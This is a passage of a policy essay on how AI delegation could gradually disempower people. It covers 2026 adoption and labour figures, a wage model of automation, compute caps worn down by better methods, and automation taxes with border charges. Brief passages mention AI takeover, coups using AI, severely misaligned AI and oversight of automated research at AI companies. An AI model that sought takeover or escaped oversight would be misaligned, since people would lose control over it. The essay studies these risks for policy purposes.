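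An international limit could help people resist disempowerment by keeping AI unable to do some jobs, since the people in those jobs could still strike. But if the public believed the limit had made AI safe, people might object less when permitted systems replaced them.

### What a limit would buy time for

If loyal AI representatives would protect people, a limit could reduce disempowerment without restricting which jobs or public offices people hand to AI. A cap or a pacing agreement would give researchers more time to learn how to make AI reliably serve its user before much stronger systems arrived. Those systems would then be better aligned and would help people notice and resist a loss of influence.

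*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for even less concern. A takeover by AI, or a coup by people who control it, might become obvious only when it was too late to stop. Gradual disempowerment would leave time to study the problem as it developed, with help from powerful AI unless that AI was severely misaligned. On this view, governments could concentrate on the sudden dangers now and deal with delegation later. But waiting can make delegation harder to reverse, because a ministry that has dismissed its experienced staff can't easily rehire them when the problem becomes clear.

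The time would also have to go towards the right kind of alignment research. A model that would never seize power might still put its developer's or government's wishes ahead of its user's. Research could make AI safe enough to raise a capability ceiling without solving that problem. OpenAI's proposed milestones concern understanding and monitoring AI, not whose side it takes in a dispute between a customer and a bank.

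The type of limit matters too. One reader asked Greenblatt what use a representative running on GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, would be against a government with tens of thousands of copies of a newer one. A training cap that bound everyone would give citizens access to models as good as the government's, provided that developers released their best systems, but it would not give them as many copies. A rule that only delayed the release of new models would widen the gap in quality, since companies could use stronger systems internally while the public waited. Greenblatt wants companies to deploy models more often for this reason.

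If Kulveit is right that representatives help only slightly, extra time for alignment would not be enough. Governments would have to use the delay to change the rules under which firms and public offices compete, while those firms and offices kept handing work to the systems they already had.

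## How much has been handed to the AI systems already in use?

By late 2026 about a quarter of American businesses used AI, and few managers said it had reduced their staff. The companies that develop AI had gone much further. At Anthropic, for example, AI wrote over 90% of the code. These figures don't measure how much influence people have lost, because an accountant who uses AI every day may keep her job and her authority, and a bank that keeps all its loan officers may still let a model make the lending decisions.

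### Use at work

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% said yes, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Figures reported in December 2026 put the share at a quarter.

Figures from before November 2025 are hard to compare with these because the bureau changed its question. It used to ask only about AI used in "producing goods or services", as the Federal Reserve (2026) noted, and now asks about AI used in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Poleg, a writer who charts the series, warns that growth does not explain all of the jump that came with the new wording.

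A count of businesses also gives a corner shop the same weight as a national bank. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Many of those workers may never have used AI themselves.

Employees report more use than businesses do. In August 2026, Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. Kemp reported in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that the figures in February were 50%, 28% and 13%. Only 41% of employees said that month that their organisation had integrated AI, so some were apparently using it on their own initiative. A company can therefore come to depend on AI for work such as its market reports before any manager decides that it should.

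So far, AI has mostly helped with individual tasks. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% of organisations reported any positive effect on operating profit, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*. Both can be true because a clerk who writes letters in half the time doesn't raise her employer's profit until the employer gives her more work or employs fewer clerks.

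### Have firms replaced people?

Managers have predicted their use of AI better than its effect on jobs. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's summary of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. Only 14% of those surveyed in 2026 said it had, and two-thirds saw little or no change, according to *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) also puts the expected share at about double the actual one.

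Managers who leave ten vacancies unfilled because of AI may not count that as an effect of AI, though they would probably remember dismissing ten people for the same reason.

The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by a former commerce secretary, tried to estimate such unfilled jobs. They projected the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present and compared the result with actual employment. On that trend, the United States would have had 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the 31.9 million it had. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think employers never hired most of the missing workers.

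The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the trend used. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, an earlier analysis by Levanon, the institute's chief economist, put it at twice as many jobs. It found that employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services in early 2026 was about 8% below where it would have been if it had kept growing at its 2015–2019 rate of 1.9% a year. With a trend of 1.5% a year, the gap would have been roughly 2.1 million jobs, and with 1%, about one million. The later estimate uses a trend that starts in 2005 and so includes the deep recession of 2008–09. That probably explains much of the difference, though the two estimates also seem to cover somewhat different jobs.

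Comparing employment with a trend can't show why the two diverged. The November report lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Levanon had already argued that the end of the boom didn't explain the gap in his own estimate, because the information sector, the closest to "tech", accounted for less than a tenth of it. He added that a temporary disturbance should fade, but the gap was widening.

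But any lasting slowdown widens such a gap every year. If growth in these industries dropped from 1.9% to zero and stayed there, the shortfall would increase by well over half a million jobs a year, whether the cause was AI, work moving abroad or a workforce that had stopped growing.

The timing also counts against AI as the main explanation. Office industries lost an average of 191,000 jobs a year over three years, after adding 569,000 a year in the 2010s, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). The decline therefore began around early 2023. About two years later, at the start of 2025, only around 9% of firms planned to use AI in the next six months, as measured by the Census Bureau's older and narrower survey question. AI could have caused the early losses only if a few large employers accounted for most of those losses, or if firms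 held back from hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

Evidence about young people is somewhat stronger. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the November report, found that the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries with widespread AI use, but had hardly changed across the wider economy. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new college graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

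Comparing graduates of different subjects helps rule out causes that affect all graduates, such as a weak economy. It is less useful for ruling out causes that affect the same subjects as AI, such as a hiring slump at technology companies. Online career profiles also show that people who graduated from 2021 onwards entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, a gap that opened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

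AI may have affected pay more than employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Claude to do to measure each occupation's exposure to AI. Real wage growth in the most exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, suggest that employers are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. But the effect was largest among the lowest earners and absent among the highest, even though firms use AI most in knowledge-intensive sectors. Low-paid workers had also received unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown might have happened anyway.

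Slow hiring can reduce workers' influence even when no one is fired. Irwin and Brown reported that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, argues that a tight job market gives workers several offers to choose from and lets them demand better conditions. An employee whose job is safe still has less bargaining power if she has no other offers.

### Who makes the decisions?

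Firms were handing decisions to machines long before today's language models existed. Lenders have relied on credit scores for decades, and airlines have long let software adjust fares. Both practices began without frontier AI, so a limit on new models would not have prevented them.

The clearest recent figures come from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a version of its model that writes and runs software. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

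An AI system carrying out a person's decision can make choices that matter. A shop owner might decide to accept returns online and leave the rest to Claude, which would then also choose how long to store customers' addresses. The owner could overrule that choice but might never learn of it.

People who knew more about the subject of a session got Claude to do more work per instruction. At least in these sessions, expertise increased delegation rather than being replaced by it. This is encouraging as long as people keep acquiring expertise, which is less certain because the job market for beginners is weak.

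People delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the roughly 250,000 Claude conversations examined in another study, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). People can delegate a task and still make the decision themselves. For example, a client can have Claude draft a contract and then decide whether to sign it. Similarly, half of the respondents in McKinsey's survey said AI helped them make better decisions, which suggests they used it as an adviser. But an adviser can gain a great deal of influence if people nearly always follow its recommendations.

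Both studies concern people who were using Claude, but conversations are a shrinking share of AI use. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. A company can connect a model directly to its purchasing software, so that orders go out without anyone typing a question. Decisions would pass to AI most completely in systems like this, and a study of conversations could not detect it.

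How often people overrule AI would be a more direct measure, but firms rarely publish it, and it is easy to misread. Suppose a model decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. A careful loan officer who catches four-fifths of the errors overrules it 40 times. If the bank buys a better model that makes only five errors, the same officer overrules it four times. An officer who has stopped reading the files never overrules it. A rate close to zero could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking. To find out which, the bank would have to plant known errors in the files or have a second person decide a sample of them from scratch.

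### Inside the AI companies

Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Reporting on Anthropic's earlier statements, The Next Web put the share at 80% (*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*), while The Decoder put it at over 90% (*Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). These figures measure only who wrote the code. An engineer may still have chosen every feature and rejected several drafts before accepting one.

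Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This is closer to a measure of authority, but the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In the ordinary sense of those words, the 88% would include a change that a person half wrote and one where a person only redirected the AI once. The remaining 12% comes closest to complete delegation. Three hypothetical changes to a program show how far the measures can differ, if "led" and "steer" have their everyday meanings.

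| How the change came about | AI wrote the code | AI led the work | A person steered or contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer designs the change in detail and AI writes it | Yes | No | Yes |
| An engineer sets a goal, AI chooses the method, and the engineer corrects it once | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| AI finds a fault and repairs it without help | Yes | Yes | No |

Anthropic's 26% covers research and development as a whole, while Google DeepMind's 88% covers only changes to code, so the two figures are compatible and don't show which company has delegated more.

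AI is also getting better at the choices researchers make during their work. Anthropic took difficult points from real research sessions and compared the next step Claude proposed with the one a researcher had chosen. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Checking the results has become the bottleneck, because Claude produces code faster than people can review it. A company in that position gains more from automating review than from faster coding, but review is where its staff exercise much of their control.

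Outsiders can confirm only part of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so that other developers would not see it. Even those who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

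METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If specialists with access to the data can't tell whether the models crossed it, a government would find it hard to measure how much work thousands of ordinary firms have handed to AI.

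### Why have other firms delegated so much less?

A bank can license models nearly as good as those Anthropic's engineers use, so access does not explain why the bank has delegated so much less to AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. An insurer that wants AI to settle claims has to connect it to old databases, rewrite its procedures, satisfy its regulator and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The difference between personal productivity and company profits fits this view, as does a finding by the consulting firm Accenture, cited by ITPro, that companies are changing their processes more slowly than they are installing AI.

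The opposing reading is that the same gap consists of work firms have yet to delegate. Anthropic's *Measuring real-world AI usage and assessing its economic implications* states that existing capabilities are set to transform the economy. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion* that about 11 million American workers may have to change occupation over the next decade, with a range of six to 16 million depending on how quickly firms adopt automation and how this affects the demand for labour. They also expect the economy to create more jobs than automation replaces, but only about one in seven of the workers who have to change occupation could move into a growing one with little or no retraining.

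These positions are less opposed than they seem when it comes to limits on frontier AI. If slow organisations are holding back delegation, firms can keep delegating for years without a better model, by finishing the reorganisation they have started. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is reassuring because slow change leaves time to reform institutions, but it gives little reason to expect a freeze to achieve much.

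A limit would matter much more if firms are holding back because the models aren't good enough. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Programming is unusually easy to check because a developer can run the code and see whether it works. A personnel manager may need two years to find out whether she hired the right person, and she never learns how the rejected candidates would have done. How software companies use AI may therefore be a poor guide to how personnel departments will use the same models.

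The figures for 2026 suggest that both obstacles are real but affect different organisations. Between February and August, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26%. Anthropic had already reorganised its work around AI, so stronger models could take on more almost as soon as they were ready. Over the same six months, daily AI use among American employees rose only from 13% to 16%, although their models were improving too. This suggests that better models were not enough to change much quickly for most employers, who would still have had plenty to delegate to existing models under a freeze.

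## What would a limit change about the pace and the end point?

Employers could keep delegating work to today's models for years, but only the work those models can do. A limit on frontier AI would determine which tasks AI remained unable to do, and for how long. Even if people did only a small share of the work, wages might stay high, because everything the machines produced would depend on that share. This is the strongest economic case for a limit, but it holds only if governments set the limit low enough and keep it there.

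### Why the last human tasks matter so much

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do every task that people can. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little computation, while walking across uneven ground takes a lot, even though people find it easy. As technology improves, machines can do tasks higher up the ranking.

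The tasks complement one another, so the economy needs all of them. Suppose a hospital automates its laboratory, records and scans but still needs nurses. It can now treat more patients, but only if it finds more nurses, so nurses' pay goes up. Automation also pushes pay down, because the laboratory staff who lost their jobs may retrain as nurses and compete for the same posts. The balance depends on how much capital (machines, buildings and computers) the economy has for each worker. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, a worker earns more than a unit of capital only while

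K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

Once machines can do enough tasks, too few are left that need people, so some people have to do work that machines can also do, for no more than a machine would cost. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, this happens when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages climb steeply until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. Workers who judged automation by their pay would see no problem until just before the drop.

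Automation also makes investment more profitable, and the resulting capital makes the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. The table shows results from their equations and parameter values at four levels of automation, with wages in the model's own units.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage before anyone adds capital | Wage once capital has caught up | Workers' share of income by then |
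|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (starting point) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 68% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 4.2 | 58% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 13.7 | 52% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Falls towards zero |

In this example, a permanent limit at 90% automation would eventually raise wages almost tenfold, while complete automation would cut them to about a third. A sudden jump to 80% would more than halve wages at first, and they would recover only as the economy built up nearly five times as much capital. After a jump to 90%, recovery would take about nineteen times as much. The figures are illustrative, but they show why the level of a limit and the speed of progress both matter. Workers' share of income also falls even while their pay rises, so relative disempowerment can accompany prosperity.

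The result depends on several conditions, most importantly that the complexity of human work has an upper limit that machines will eventually reach. If there are always enough harder tasks, wages can rise forever even without an agreement, but if those tasks run out, wages collapse at full automation however much people save.

Workers must also be able to move into the tasks that remain. When Korinek and Suh let workers' skills differ, a shrinking group of highly skilled people earns more and more while most workers lose out. Everyone in their model finds work at some wage, so the model leaves out the lost demand that drives the Layoff Trap.

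Scarce land, minerals or energy make the outlook for wages worse. In a simulation where such resources receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines, although some tasks always remain for them. Automation in that simulation gradually approaches 100%, so an early enough ceiling might prevent the collapse in wages.

However, automated research could raise wages again. Korinek and Suh find that if machines speed up technological progress enough, wages rise even after labor is no longer scarce. A limit that held back this research would also prevent that recovery.

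*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* claims that a halt would work against mass unemployment. The wage model gives a reason to believe this, provided that the halt comes while enough tasks are still not automated. It supports a halt at 80% or 90% automation far better than one at 99%, where the economy would need enormous investment before wages recovered.

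### What slower progress could buy

Korinek and Suh also tested a deliberate slowdown. In their main AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. A government that wants the fastest possible wage growth does nothing until year 14, then holds automation back, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all of the output it could have had. This government controls how much work machines do, whatever they are capable of. A limit on capability could achieve the same result only by keeping machines unable to do the work.

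The speed of automation can matter even if harder human tasks never run out. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages grow fastest when the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 9% a year. If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, automation outpaces investment and wages collapse. In their model, slowing the rate from 20% to 10% would therefore turn a wage collapse into rapid wage growth. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) makes the more general point that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if it is never complete. Nobody knows where the threshold lies in a real economy, but a modest slowdown near it could make a large difference to wages.

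The political argument for more time is simpler. Amodei wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate. On his account, extra time is valuable only if people can use it. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

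Delegation passes that test better now than it did in 2023. A legislature can study benefits offices that already use AI and ask why graduates in subjects exposed to AI are struggling to find work. It would also still have time to act in most workplaces. If daily AI use among American employees kept rising at the slow pace of February to August 2026, it would go from 16% to 28% in two more years.

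But governments could easily waste the extra time. They have to turn deliberation into rules before the people who want those rules lose their leverage. Firms would spend the same two years reorganising around existing models, and Amodei himself expects that under pacing, progress "will still seem fast".

A limit could also do harm when it ends. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, warns of "overhangs", in which progress builds up behind a restraint and then hits a civilisation that has not adapted to it. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a burst of automation takes over many tasks at once. Wages collapse and start growing again only around year nine, when investment has caught up. That burst comes from rapid technical progress, but suddenly lifting a long freeze could have a similar effect. A ceiling that rose in small steps would give the economy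 more time to adjust.

### A freeze, an expert ceiling and pacing

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, the next 20 years would still bring a revolution comparable in magnitude to the internet. He argued that people have hardly begun to explore what existing models can do, or the software and businesses they could build on top of them. Even in Plan S, his team's strictest scenario, governments ban new models but let people keep running the old ones and build more data centres for them.

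This is a guess, but it fits how slowly most firms have adopted AI, which leaves much of their work still to delegate. The comparison with the internet is more about the size of the change than its kind. Online shops displaced many high-street ones, but people ran the new shops too. A shop that let AI choose its stock, prices and suppliers would need fewer people in charge.

The freeze would still protect work that existing models do badly even with better software around them. In the wage model, the freeze would hold Φ below 100%. Pay would differ greatly depending on whether Φ stopped closer to 60% or 90%, and the number of institutions that still needed people would differ even more.

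Plan A sets its ceiling much higher. In the mid-2030s, governments pause once AI is as good as top human experts in basically every profession. Kokotajlo describes this AI as like people, only cheaper, faster and more numerous, with a population that could double once or twice a year. It can do desk jobs first, then physical ones as factories produce robots. This level of capability is close to the bottom row of the table, which helps explain why only 8% of Americans still have jobs in the scenario.

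A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan points out that under this ceiling people would use AI to get business advice, engineer products and plan election campaigns. The critic says the plan would allow up to a hundred billion H100-equivalents of monitored computing for inference, about twelve for every person on Earth. Such a ceiling might prevent a takeover by superintelligence, but it would do very little to stop people from delegating to AI.

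A slightly lower ceiling could have a very different economic effect, since wages in the model jump between 90% and 100%. Governments would find it hard to set a ceiling that precisely, because AI is better at some kinds of work than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding test than its place on the scale predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test involving images. If a ceiling applied to the overall score, developers could specialise their models in whatever work employers paid for most. A model might automate programming completely and still stay under the ceiling because it was poor at other tasks, such as reading maps.

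A limit that only slows AI progress would not change the end point. Ho and colleagues measured abilities that had been improving fast enough to multiply the length of tasks models can complete, in terms of the time people take to do them, by about 7.6 each year. At half speed, that gain would take two years. A firm planning to replace its analysts would have to wait longer for a good enough model, but it would have no reason to drop the plan.

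| Position of the limit | Work that AI could still take over | Work that would stay with people |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's models | Everything existing models can do, as firms reorganise and the software around the models improves | Tasks that existing models do badly |
| Ceiling at top-expert level | Nearly all desk work, and physical work as fast as robots become available | Jobs for which customers or the law insist on a person |
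| Pacing alone | Whatever each new model can do, but later | Nothing permanently |

### How better methods wear down a fixed cap

A cap on computation would not freeze AI progress if researchers kept finding better methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) for the estimate that training efficiency triples each year. Ho and colleagues estimate a larger gain of about six times a year.

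Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, if training methods became three times as efficient each year, the largest legal training run after three years would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods. With sixfold yearly gains, it would achieve what now takes 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The cap would become as permissive as Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is today in just over six years at the slower rate, or just under four at the faster one.

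The erosion would take time to affect the best available AI, because people could keep using models trained before the cap. If the strongest of these took 10^26 operations to train, a new model under the cap would match it after a little over four years of threefold annual gains, or about two and a half years of sixfold annual gains. Until then, new models would mostly offer cheaper ways to do what the old ones already did.

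Delegation to AI could become steadily cheaper even if a cap on frontier models held. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that better methods may cut the cost of existing abilities faster than they extend the frontier. For example, developers can use distillation to train a small model to imitate a larger one. Cheaper access to existing abilities may matter more for delegation than for the risk of a takeover. An insurer doesn't need the strongest model to settle claims for cracked windscreens.

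Cheaper chips would also let companies run more AI under the cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by about 30% each year. The cap counts operations, so lower prices would not loosen it, but at that rate a company could buy more than twice as much inference for the same money after three years.

The threefold and sixfold figures may overstate what developers could achieve with small training runs. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), developers who kept increasing their computing power became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers gained far less, closer to their gains from better hardware. If progress depends this much on scale, a cap on computation would also slow the discovery of better methods.

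*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference in two formulas. Let C be a model's ability, A the quality of the training methods and T the computation used. Researchers usually assume

C = A × T,

so that doubling A is as good as doubling T. In an extreme case of dependence on scale,

C = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better methods then help only until A reaches T. If a cap fixed T, ability would stop at T × T however clever the researchers were.

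The evidence is divided. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested for a similar dependence on scale and found it negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that past progress has favoured large runs, but suggests this may be because developers kept building larger ones. Under a lasting cap, developers might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody has observed the whole industry under a cap, so the rate could start well below threefold and rise as researchers adjusted.

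Governments could lower the cap to keep up. To cancel threefold annual gains, they would have to cut it to a third of its level every year. After three years it would be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the threshold at which monitoring begins under MIRI's draft. To cancel sixfold annual gains, they would have to cut it below that threshold within the same three years. Inspectors would then need to track many more training runs, including much smaller ones.

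The alternative, which MIRI proposes, is to restrict research too. Under its proposal, inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Carlsmith considers research much harder to restrain than computing power, because it is harder to monitor. If research continued in secret, any chips outside the agreement would become more useful every year.

### Moving chips from training to inference

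A limit on training would also free some of the chips that AI companies now use for it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo suggested a domestic rule that the United States could adopt before any international deal. Under this rule, AI companies would have to use 80% of their computing budget to serve customers, leaving only 20% for research and training. He thinks they now use "maybe half" for research and training, and that the rule might slow progress by 25% to 50%. At that pace, a year's progress would take 16 months to two years.

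Customers would get more AI. If a company has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 of them to serve customers, the rule would double that number to 80,000. If it already uses half for customers, as Kokotajlo's rough figure implies, the supply would rise by 60%. He expects prices to fall a little and counts this as an advantage of the rule.

Plan A would bring about the same shift more directly. During a temporary halt to training, engineers would refit existing data centres so that the centres could run models for customers but not carry out large training runs. Chips bought to build the next model would then be used to serve customers.

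For many firms, the extra chips would make little difference. A single H100 could process the yearly claims of about eight insurers like the hypothetical one described earlier, if it ran as efficiently as it does in training. How much such an insurer delegates depends on its procedures and the quality of the model, so a slightly lower price wouldn't change it. More chips matter most for heavy uses, such as AI agents that work for hours on one project or run a purchasing department around the clock.

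Korinek and Suh's model suggests how moving chips from training to inference could affect wages. Suppose a new AI system can do a set of tasks, but there aren't enough chips to run it on all of them, so people still do the rest. Each additional chip then replaces some of these workers and lowers wages, until no people are left in those tasks. After that, more chips raise wages, because they increase the output that the remaining human work helps to produce. Moving chips to inference would take the economy through both stages sooner. Wages might recover earlier, but people would also lose those tasks earlier and would not get them back when wages recovered.

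The shift might not last. AI companies buy chips partly to train better models, so a strict limit could lead them to order fewer. The supply of chips for serving customers would then jump when the limit came into force and grow more slowly afterwards. MIRI's draft would slow that growth further because it restricts research on better chips.

### Would rivalry move from building models to deploying them?

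If companies could no longer win customers with a better model, they might compete harder to deploy the permitted ones. No government has imposed such a limit, so the evidence is indirect. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 points of one another on a scale that the frontier climbs by 0.55 points a year, a difference of roughly four months. A freeze would let most of the others catch up. Companies selling nearly identical products usually compete on price and service, which here would mean making it cheaper and easier to delegate work to AI.

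Some supporters of limits would welcome this. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and says it would be much better for the world if they automated other people's jobs first and their own last. He worries that a few companies could race to superintelligence while everyone else fell behind. Spreading AI widely is therefore one of Plan A's four principles. But spreading AI more evenly among firms and countries may also speed up the replacement of people within them.

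Governments could shift their rivalry in a similar way. The critic of Plan A estimates that the United States leads China by perhaps eight months in model quality, while China leads in industrial robots, humanoid robots and electricity production. If both countries froze their models, the American lead would shrink and the Chinese advantages would remain. That would give American officials a reason to compensate by using AI more widely in offices and the armed forces, and Chinese officials a reason to put it into factories.

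The AI Futures Project expects AI deployment under the agreement it proposes to become fast enough to worry governments. In its scenario, governments respond by using tradable permits for computing power and robots to limit economic growth to about one doubling a year. This is a forecast by the plan's supporters, not evidence of how firms have behaved.

The adoption figures for 2026 suggest a weaker effect. AI companies already have strong reasons to sell to businesses, yet daily use at work has risen slowly. More salespeople and lower prices may not do much to speed up adoption at a bank that still has to rewrite its procedures. Under pacing, companies would also keep competing to build better models, so only part of their effort would shift to sales and deployment. An early sign of a larger shift would be a rise in the share of computing power that AI companies use to serve customers. Anthropic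 has proposed measuring how companies divide that power.

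## What kind of agreement would act on delegation itself?

An agreement on delegation would have to cover the firms and public offices that use AI, as well as the companies that train it. Governments could tax the replacement of people with AI, ration the computing power that runs AI, reserve certain decisions for people, or stop AI systems from owning property and trading. Most of these measures already appear in some country's law or in a published proposal, though usually for a purpose other than keeping people in control.

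### An automation tax with a border adjustment

In the Layoff Trap example, a tax equal to 31.5% of a wage on each automated task lowers automation from 66.5% to 35%, but the example has no foreign producers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that if only one country taxes automation, the tax could push automation offshore. They suggest either coordination between countries or a border adjustment, which charges importers for a tax that foreign producers don't pay.

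They don't work out how large the charge would have to be. The two-country calculation below extends their example and is not a result of theirs. It uses their formula for a firm's cost per unit of output:

w − sα + (k/2)α²

This is the wage, minus what the firm saves by automating a share α of its tasks, plus the cost of integrating the AI. As before, w = 1, s = 0.7 and k = 1. An untaxed firm abroad automates 66.5% of its tasks and produces a unit for 0.76. A taxed firm at home automates 35%, so each unit costs it 0.82 to produce plus 0.11 in tax, or 0.93 in total. An import charge of about 0.17 per unit, or 23% of the foreign firm's cost, would remove the advantage of producing abroad.

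If the government returned the tax revenue to home firms as a lump sum, the gap would shrink to about 0.06. Some gap would remain because home firms would still use more human labour than the cheapest method requires. Firms would also have to stay in the country to receive the refund, because a firm that could move abroad and keep it would still save 0.17 on every unit.

| Tax per automated task | Tasks automated at home | Home cost per unit, with tax | Import charge needed | Import charge needed if firms get the revenue back |
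|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 0.76 | None | None |
| 0.14 | 52.5% | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.315 | 35% | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 0.49 | 17.5% | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 0.665 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Even without relocation, a government acting alone would probably set the tax too low. Suppose each country has five of the ten firms and all ten sell in the same market. When a firm lays off workers, half of the resulting loss in sales then falls on foreign firms. A government that counted only its own firms' losses would choose a tax of 0.14. If both governments did this, firms in both countries would automate 52.5% of their tasks. The governments could lower that to 35% only by agreeing on the higher rate.

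The 0.315 rate is on the low side because it was calculated without giving any weight to workers. In the model, a government that valued a dollar of wages a quarter as much as a dollar of profit would want only 17.5% automation, and one that valued wages half as much as profits would want none. A government that wanted to preserve people's influence might choose one of the higher rates needed to reach these levels, and would then need a larger charge at the border.

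Even an inexact tax rate can do some good. Half the recommended tax would leave automation at about 51%, but it would recover three-quarters of the profit that firms lose through excess automation, provided the revenue was returned to them. The first cuts in automation help most because they remove the tasks where AI saves a firm the least.

A flat charge of 0.17 on every imported unit would protect home producers but give foreign firms no reason to employ more people. The importing country could instead charge 0.315 per unit multiplied by the share of tasks the foreign firm had automated. A firm that automated 66.5% of its tasks would pay 0.21 per unit, and one that automated 35% would pay 0.11. This would reward the firm for keeping people, at least in the part of its business that served the taxing country. But the customs office would need to know how the firm had divided the work between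 people and machines, which it couldn't learn by inspecting the product.

Much of the work that AI takes over never passes through customs. A foreign insurer can sell policies online and settle claims with AI in its own country. Many governments already collect value-added tax on digital services from abroad, so they could tax such an insurer too. A domestic insurer that rented AI in a foreign data centre would be easier to tax, because it would owe the tax as the employer that replaced its clerks, wherever the AI ran.

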